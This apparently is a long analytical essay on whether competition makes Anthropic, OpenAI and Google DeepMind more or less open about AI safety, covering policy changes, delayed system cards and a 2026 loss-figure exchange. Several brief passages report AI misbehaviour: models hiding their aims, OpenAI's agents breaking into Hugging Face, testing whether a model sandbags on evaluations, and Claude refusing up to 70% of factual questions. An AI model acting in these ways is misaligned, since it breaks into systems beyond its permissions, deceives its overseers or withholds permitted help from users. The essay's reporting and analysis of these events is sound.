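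Some of Anthropic's safety disclosures may also bring in business. In 2026 the company reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 each. The report was a serious warning, but it was also an excellent advertisement for the company's skill at writing software, and it could attract customers who don't care about safety at all. If that happens often, transparency and market success will go together mainly because both reflect how capable the models are.

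### Why customers choose Anthropic

The best and oldest survey evidence that buyers want safety comes from Menlo's 2024 survey, in which 46% of organisations that changed models cited security and safety. By the following summer, Menlo Ventures (2025) concluded that performance drove these decisions. Of the roughly 150 technical leaders it questioned, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had changed suppliers. Those who changed suppliers number about 17, too few to show much about why customers switch.

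Menlo Ventures attributes Anthropic's rise mainly to coding, where Anthropic had 42% of the market and OpenAI 21%. It also credits a training method that works especially well for code, because a computer can check the answers, and Anthropic's early work on models that use tools over many steps. It doesn't list a reputation for safety among the reasons. As an investor in Anthropic, Menlo would have had good reason to mention safety if customers kept bringing it up. However, it surveyed people who build AI applications, and a bank's compliance department might have answered differently.

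These customers also change models quickly, which suggests that few of them study the safety documents first. Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025. Within a month, 45% of its users had moved to the mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, while the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. Also in May, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for the largest Claude 4 model, because testing had suggested that it might help novices build a bioweapon. Publishing this concern did not visibly put customers off the Claude 4 family.

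Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) instead credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. That fits with OpenAI's lead in users.

Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes only a modest claim about customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. His main example is hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers, although he has an obvious interest in making the effect sound large.

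Hiring could still connect openness with revenue. If good researchers prefer a company that publishes its risks, that company will build better models, which customers will buy for their performance. Safety would then contribute to sales even though no buyer would name it in a survey. The only evidence for this here is Amodei's account, and the advantage may be shrinking. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some of them accuse it of pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. In November a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

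A customer might also trust the brand without reading anything. Few people read a car maker's crash tests, but many have a vague idea of which cars are safe. A developer's documents could similarly shape its reputation through the journalists and researchers who read them. This would give the company some reason to publish but little reason to be candid, because its reputation could last even if the documents became less informative. To tell whether buyers rely on the documents or on reputation, a survey would have to ask whether anyone on their staff had read a system card and whether anything in it had changed a purchase. Menlo's 2025 results don't cover either question.

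### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic lost a customer over a public stand on safety. It refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have allowed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for dangers to national security.

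The courts have so far disagreed about this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

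Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the months after the designation, so any business it lost over the dispute was small next to what it gained. Some companies could easily have stayed away, and others could easily have come to Anthropic because it had stood up to the Pentagon, but we can't tell from total revenue whether either happened.

On 24 February, in the same month as the clash, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when its safeguards weren't ready. Customers who cared about safety therefore had new reasons both to trust the company and to doubt it. The sales figures for that spring can't separate the effects of the two events, and both probably mattered less than how well the models wrote code.

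The quarrel was also about how customers may use the models, not what Anthropic publishes about them. The military work exposed a gap in what the company knows about that use, and a developer can't disclose what its customer keeps secret. Reports linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike that killed about 120 children. When journalists pressed Amodei, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, according to the Future of Life Institute. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

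### How the commitment to pause weakened

The RSP originally set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop. According to the 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

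The commitment always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote, and that many people thought the promise was binding while Anthropic did little to correct them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic insider also admits that it was easy to think the promise was binding.

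Smaller changes followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May, the same month it first put its security standard for more dangerous models into effect, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect those models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level.

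Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but protection against theft by the most capable governments became a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. The US government had become less interested in regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards were probably impossible for any one company to implement alone, and the research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible.

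The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. The company with the best safety grade has thus come close to admitting that competition weakens safety commitments. Its argument would also justify relaxing almost any commitment, since some competitor will usually be less careful.

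The old rules also discouraged transparency, because once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to add very expensive safeguards or even stop work. In terms of disclosure theory, the pause commitment penalized publishing bad news. Without that commitment, Anthropic can say that a model is dangerous and release it anyway. The company may well become more candid, but what it discloses will have less effect on what it does.

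The critics mostly accept that the competitive problem is real. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, while a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk will get much less attention. They came to prefer the new policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and thought openly dropping a promise was better than leaving in place one the company would not follow. They still argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also worry that other developers will weaken their commitments without adding new disclosures.

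The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, describing a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place. Its new Risk Reports may have made up for the weaker commitment, which would explain why its overall score hardly changed despite the large policy change.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay depends on its position in the race. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match them, and to delay until it does. The policy makes no firm promise for a close race in which some of these competitors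 lack strong safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The policy is therefore stricter when Anthropic has a large lead than when the race is close. If other developers reason the same way, leadership and safety will be connected partly because leadership promotes safety.

Anthropic has been open about this. The policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) has every recent version with the changes marked, and the policy itself includes a change log going back to 2023, so anyone can see which promises were removed. A company that had never published a framework could have changed its mind in private and avoided most of the criticism.

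### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover business risks. Nolan highlights a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual for a company trying to sell shares. Anthropic also warns that models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at hiding their aims, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions.

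The prospectus is also the best source on how the company thinks its safety positions could harm its business. In it, Anthropic warns that the fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The revenue figures suggest that little of this had happened by then.

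Competition could harm Anthropic more than the Pentagon's hostility, which deprives it of one large customer and damages its reputation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to build better models, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Many of its critics in the safety community want to ban this practice. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, a long pause would endanger the whole company.

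These warnings are weak evidence of voluntary openness. A company that omits a serious risk from its prospectus can face lawsuits when its share price falls, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. Lawyers have the opposite incentive with a system card, because each admission may give someone material for a lawsuit. The prospectus is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

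Mowshowitz still thinks it plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the control of AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. His complaint is compatible with Nolan's surprise, because the warnings are extraordinary next to those of most companies but mild for one whose chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

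Anthropic has different incentives with different audiences. Investors may dislike hearing that the company will give up profit for safety, while researchers, regulators and the public may like it. A month after the prospectus came out, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the company stressed these sacrifices much less to investors. The difference doesn't make either document false, but it is a reason to distrust the emphasis of both.

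Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He was at least partly wrong, because on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its control over the model's behaviour. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could grow if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

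Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could at least have asked whether a model had reached a published threshold and whether the required safeguards were ready. This time Anthropic itself chose when to stop and will judge when it has done enough.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not think that a short delay would do much harm, and some may have welcomed it. But rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so they may have been buying because its models seemed powerful. The delay was also modest. Anthropic will try out a wait of 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

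## OpenAI: the early market leader under pressure from rivals

Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business use halved between the end of 2023 and mid-2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned less revenue than Anthropic for the first time, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), although it still has the most users. If competition makes companies less open, OpenAI should have published less as its lead shrank.

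### Two declines at the same time

OpenAI's standing on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has fallen. Among the six companies scored in every edition (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), it went from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025. Its score dropped by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| | Share of business use | Change in FMTI score, 2024 to 2025 |
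|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% at the end of 2023, 25% in mid-2025 | −14 |
| Anthropic | 32% in mid-2025 | −5 |
| Google | 20% in mid-2025 | −6 |
| Meta | 9% in mid-2025 | −29 |

The harder questions of 2025 probably explain part of OpenAI's fall, but its competitors faced them too, and Anthropic and Google lost far fewer points. Anthropic's small loss is more surprising because it did not write its own report that year, as it had in 2024, and doing so would probably have raised its score. Wan and colleagues found that by then Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more. The two exceptions were a reward scheme for people who find flaws in the models and a policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

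The table fits the prediction that companies losing ground cut disclosure the most. Anthropic and Google were gaining business customers, and their disclosure scores fell by five or six points. OpenAI's market share halved, and its score fell by 14. Meta's score fell the most, and Menlo Ventures says Meta's main model release of 2025 was disappointing in practical use.

Four companies are far too few to show that a shrinking lead caused the secrecy, and other things changed at OpenAI in the same years. It began selling reasoning models and hid most of their reasoning. Copyright lawsuits gave every developer a new reason to withhold details about training data, which the index covers at length. OpenAI was also changing its corporate structure. Any of these changes could have lowered its score even without competition from Anthropic.

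Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about the six months before its mid-2025 survey. A company can lose share in a market growing that fast and still increase its sales, so OpenAI may have felt less pressure than the fall in its share from 50% to 25% suggests.

The opposite explanation, that OpenAI lost customers because it disclosed less, is even harder to believe. Most of the buyers Menlo surveyed chose based on performance, and probably few of them had heard of the FMTI.

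### Releases without a system card

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to its highest-paying subscribers. It published the system card on 25 February, as it was opening the tool to more customers. In the card, OpenAI said it had carried out safety tests and internal reviews before the first release. If so, only the publication was late, but subscribers used the agent for three weeks before outsiders could examine any test results.

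OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models without a system card on 14 April 2025, promoting it especially for programming. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave a smaller version to all users.

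When CyberScoop asked for a fuller explanation, OpenAI pointed to two documents. One was its safety framework, which covers a new release only if the model could plausibly reach a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't address. The other was a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritize safety testing for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier".

The second standard depends on what rivals have released. When OpenAI was well ahead in 2023, almost any new flagship model it released went beyond the industry frontier. Once others caught up, OpenAI could release a model better than any it had sold before and still fall outside that commitment, because a competitor already sold one as good. A shrinking lead can therefore reduce how much a company is committed to testing and reporting, even if nobody there decides to be more secretive.

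Two days after releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI released its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a full one. It reported that neither model reached its "High" danger threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI evidently had staff available to write a card that week and chose to write one only for the models it considered most capable. GPT-4.1 was aimed at programmers, among whom Anthropic had twice OpenAI's share, but the need to save time where OpenAI was furthest behind does not seem to explain the missing card.

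That choice is defensible if a system card is meant to warn of catastrophes, since a weaker model is unlikely to cause one that a stronger model could not. It is harder to justify to customers, who need to know how the model they are using behaves. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

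The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", and cited Deep Research as a case where it had done so. OpenAI evidently does not take "with" to mean "at the same time as". Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

### The rival-release clause

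Under a more controversial provision in the same update, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Normally, the company must not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

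The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets conditions for loosening safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, then judge that looser safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

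In a hypothetical case, 100 people want help building a weapon. OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them, but a rival's new model would stop only 20. If all 100 try both models, 80 succeed whatever OpenAI does. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped only 30, still no more than 80 would succeed, and OpenAI would remain more protective than the rival. It would therefore have met both conditions.

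This works only if attackers look for the model with the weakest safeguards. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and some people who would never look for an obscure competitor's model might well try to misuse ChatGPT. Weaker safeguards would then do additional harm, and the condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from adopting them. However, OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and would be making it while losing business to a company with fewer restrictions.

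The clause also lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. If several companies adopt similar rules, each can keep its promises while weakening its safeguards until they are only slightly better than those of the same reckless competitor. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises are fixed.

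The clause might conceivably have the opposite effect. When a shop promises to match any competitor's price, competitors have less reason to cut prices, because a cut won't win them many customers. Similarly, a developer might be tempted to release a dangerous model while OpenAI is still building safeguards for its own, but it would gain less if it expected OpenAI to follow within days. However, the conditions that make the clause safer also make OpenAI slower to respond, which weakens any deterrent.

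The effect on transparency is mixed too. To use the clause, OpenAI must announce the change and show that its safeguards are still better, so it would have to publish more than usual just when competition was most intense. The announcement would also bring very bad publicity. That gives the company a reason not to use the clause, which is good, but also a reason to conclude that its model never reached the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

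OpenAI considers public evidence about the safeguards on rival models when deciding whether its own are sufficient. A competitor that had good safeguards but published nothing about them could look careless, and OpenAI might relax its requirements in response to a danger that didn't exist. The requirement to confirm the facts rigorously should prevent this, but it is difficult to confirm what another company keeps private.

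Anthropic had introduced a similar exception six months earlier but put it in a footnote, whereas OpenAI announced its version in a blog post. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, but said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

OpenAI has since published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and Europe. In it, the company describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

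### Openness to outside testers

OpenAI has been more cooperative than Anthropic in some respects. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), OpenAI was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 FMTI, and Anthropic was not. Writing a report means answering 100 questions for academics who will publish a score, which takes staff time and offers little commercial reward. Anthropic still disclosed more, so a company's willingness to write its own report is a poor guide to how much it has made public.

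OpenAI led the risk assessment domain of the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the only one of the six domains in which Anthropic did not come first. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with running a wider range of tests and working with a variety of external testers, and praised its regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use of its models. Most of the institute's criticisms were about what happens after the tests. It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess a model's risks before the company's staff use it widely.

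In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models on most measures, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on bioweapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements but often gave no answer.

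The public thus learned something important about GPT-4.1 from OpenAI's main competitor, four months after OpenAI had decided the model didn't need a system card. System cards normally contain this sort of information. The result doesn't prove GPT-4.1 was dangerous to the public, since a model can be willing to help with a weapon without knowing enough to be useful.

Buyers can't check a developer's safety claims, and an exchange of this kind partly solves that problem. A rival has the expertise to run difficult tests and a commercial reason to look for faults. But it also has a reason to be polite, because the other company is about to publish a report on its models. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

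### The dismissals of October 2026

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff can talk to outside testers. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and the company replied the next day.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers over a "breach of trust". It said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the researchers had done.

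ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

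Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may be withholding specifics for legal reasons or to protect its secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs have an interest in saying it was for a noble cause. Both accounts could also be largely true, since a researcher who tells an evaluator more than the rules allow, because he thinks the evaluator needs it, is both breaking a confidentiality policy and putting safety first.

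Either way, the dismissals probably made disclosure riskier for the people who remain. Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain documents and point out what is missing from them. After three colleagues have lost their jobs in such a dispute, a sensible employee will check with a lawyer before answering a difficult question. The three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement inside the company, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work there.

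### Publishing for competitors to read

Six weeks later OpenAI voluntarily published information it had good commercial reasons to keep secret. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a measure of the progress of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, along with a figure for a model the company was still using only internally.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pachocki admits that the figures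 give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers common safety measures more urgent.

Outsiders used the numbers to study how OpenAI's models had improved. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came almost three years apart. OpenAI must therefore have made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training. This information would be useful to any competitor deciding how to allocate its computing power.

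The disclosure also benefited OpenAI, because the figures made its research look as if it was speeding up, in a month when the company was raising money from investors. The figures come from a small set of text taken from OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Under Pachocki's version, each company would promise to stay below a limit, based on loss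 and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's contribution but has reservations about using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Developers could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make their models more capable by putting more effort into that stage.

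Anthropic's quick response is at odds with what Jin found among health insurers, where one company's openness seemed to leave the next with less to gain from following. The audience may explain the difference. Hardly any customers choose a model by its pretraining loss, so neither company was trying to stand out to buyers. The pressure came from researchers and commentators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", and Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to follow four days before it did. Altman also linked the figures to a White House accord in which developers had agreed to set common safety standards, so governments were probably part of the audience.

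OpenAI made this disclosure when it was well behind Anthropic in revenue, which counts against the idea that companies under pressure always become more secretive. But loss figures show how fast a company's models are improving, not how they behaved in safety tests. Both companies also gave up less in the exchange than it appeared. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the text a developer uses and on how its models divide words into pieces, so one company's figures can't easily be compared with another's. A common limit would require comparable figures, so each company would have to let its competitors see who was ahead.

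## Google DeepMind: frontier models inside an established company

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on money from customers and investors to keep building models. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, belongs to a company that was making large profits from search advertising long before chatbots became popular. Google can therefore keep funding Gemini even if it loses some customers over a poor record on safety transparency. But an embarrassing safety report may also hurt Google more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google's search engine, cloud business and office software share its name.

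### How Gemini reaches its users

Many people use Gemini without having chosen it over another model, because it is built into Google's search results and the email and document software that their employers pay for. Businesses can also buy it through Google's cloud platform. In mid-2026 Google appeared to be building new DeepMind models into products across the company, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). Much of what Google announced at that year's developer conference, including personal agents and search tools, ran on Gemini 3.5.

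Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from its other revenue. When Gemini answers a search query, any money comes from advertisers. If Google were to add Gemini to a $12 office software subscription and raise the price to $14, the AI revenue could be the extra $2, the full $14 if the customer would otherwise have moved to Microsoft, or nothing if the customer never wanted the AI. Cloud revenue includes payments from customers who rent Google's computers to run other companies' models.

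Menlo put Google's share of business spending on model APIs at 9% in September 2026. That figure partly reflects how Google competes for software developers, but it is a poor measure of how many people rely on Gemini.

Google's other income also gives it more freedom to compete on price. It launched its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, at half price. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model's cost per task on the firm's own test as $1.99, compared with $3.26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got the same score. At full price, Argon would cost $3.98. Google can keep a discount going for longer than other developers can, and a lower price may attract more customers than a better system card.

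### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card (Google's term for a system card). TIME reports that within days Google made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to do so "asap".

Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, but gives no results for them. It does report that the model broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points for text. The card doesn't give the starting rate, so a reader can't tell whether violations had become rare. Google named the main safety limitations as refusing too many harmless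 requests and sometimes sounding "preachy".

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with detailed test results. In the version of the card dated 9 May, Google reports that the model had not reached any "critical capability level", the point at which it might pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. But it had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. The March model solved 4 of the 12 hard problems in Google's broad test of hacking skills, and 1 of 13 in a separate test of autonomous attacks. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

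Google's testing schedule may explain part of the delay. It ran its dangerous-capability tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, and did not necessarily repeat them all for each new model. If one model stayed below the alert thresholds, Google assumed that no model developed before the next round of tests would reach a critical level. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident about Gemini 2.5. The assumption depends on fairly gradual progress, so it is least reliable for a model advertised as far ahead of its competitors.

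The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 12 weeks after the release.

Google had enough people who could write about safety. In April 2025 it also published a 145-page paper on how it planned to keep much more advanced AI safe, and the review *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* praised the company for writing the plan down and sharing it. A general plan is easier for a company to publish than a model card, since it doesn't delay a launch or reveal a fault in a product already on sale.

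### The Seoul commitments and the "experimental" defence

Google had promised several times to report on its models. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes its pledge at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases that went beyond the state of the art. Google accepted a similar G7 code of conduct that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for "public transparency" about safety evaluations unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Signatories also agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in assessing risks.

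Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies failing to keep even these promises were releasing models too quickly in a rush to dominate the field. When the first card appeared, he called it "meager" in Fortune.

Google's main defence was that 2.5 Pro was "experimental", as Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April. She said that Google had already run safety tests and used such releases to collect feedback from a limited rollout. It would publish the card at the production launch. But Google had just given the model to all its free users, a much wider release than a trial with a few thousand volunteers, for which this policy would be reasonable. Google also labelled the March model inconsistently, calling it a "Preview" in the April card and renaming it "Experimental" in May.

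OpenAI responded similarly that month, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Each company stood by its general promise to publish but argued that the promise did not yet apply, or did not apply at all, to the model people were asking about.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their work. They also rejected the "experimental" defence, arguing that the label doesn't remove a company's obligations for a model that anyone can use.

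Google denied breaking its commitments, and its denial was defensible on timing because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline. A late report can therefore satisfy the wording, though it is much less useful to people already using the model.

Google's case on outside testing was weaker. In April it did not answer when journalists asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute had examined the model. In August it told TIME that the institute had, along with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In the same exchange, Google described checks by the institute as "part of our development process", but said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

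### Shorter delays by 2026

Google took much less time to report on Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026, and selected users got it first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the model's safety, followed two hours later.

| Release | Public access | First safety document | Results of dangerous-capability tests |
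|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 25 March 2025 | 16 April (22 days) | 28 April (34 days) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 6 May 2025 | By 9 May (3 days at most) | By 9 May (3 days at most) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October (same day) | By 17 October (4 days at most) |

The last cell gives the date of a LessWrong forum post that quotes the full report. The report itself may have come out earlier. Selected users had access to Argon for up to 13 days before the safety post, a far smaller exposure than in 2025. Google could publish quickly for the May version of 2.5 Pro because it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and otherwise relied on its results for the March version.

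Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), at more than 90 pages, is also much fuller than the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, with a section on independent testing for each, and the risk of losing control of a model. One section is about whether Argon could recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

These three releases don't include Gemini 3 or the models that followed it, so they don't show whether Google improved steadily or only with Argon. They also can't show how much of the improvement was voluntary, because California and the European Union had new disclosure laws by then.

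Still, Google published sooner and in more detail after its share of the business market had fallen by more than half, by Menlo's estimates. If losing customers generally made developers more secretive, Google should have published later and in less detail.

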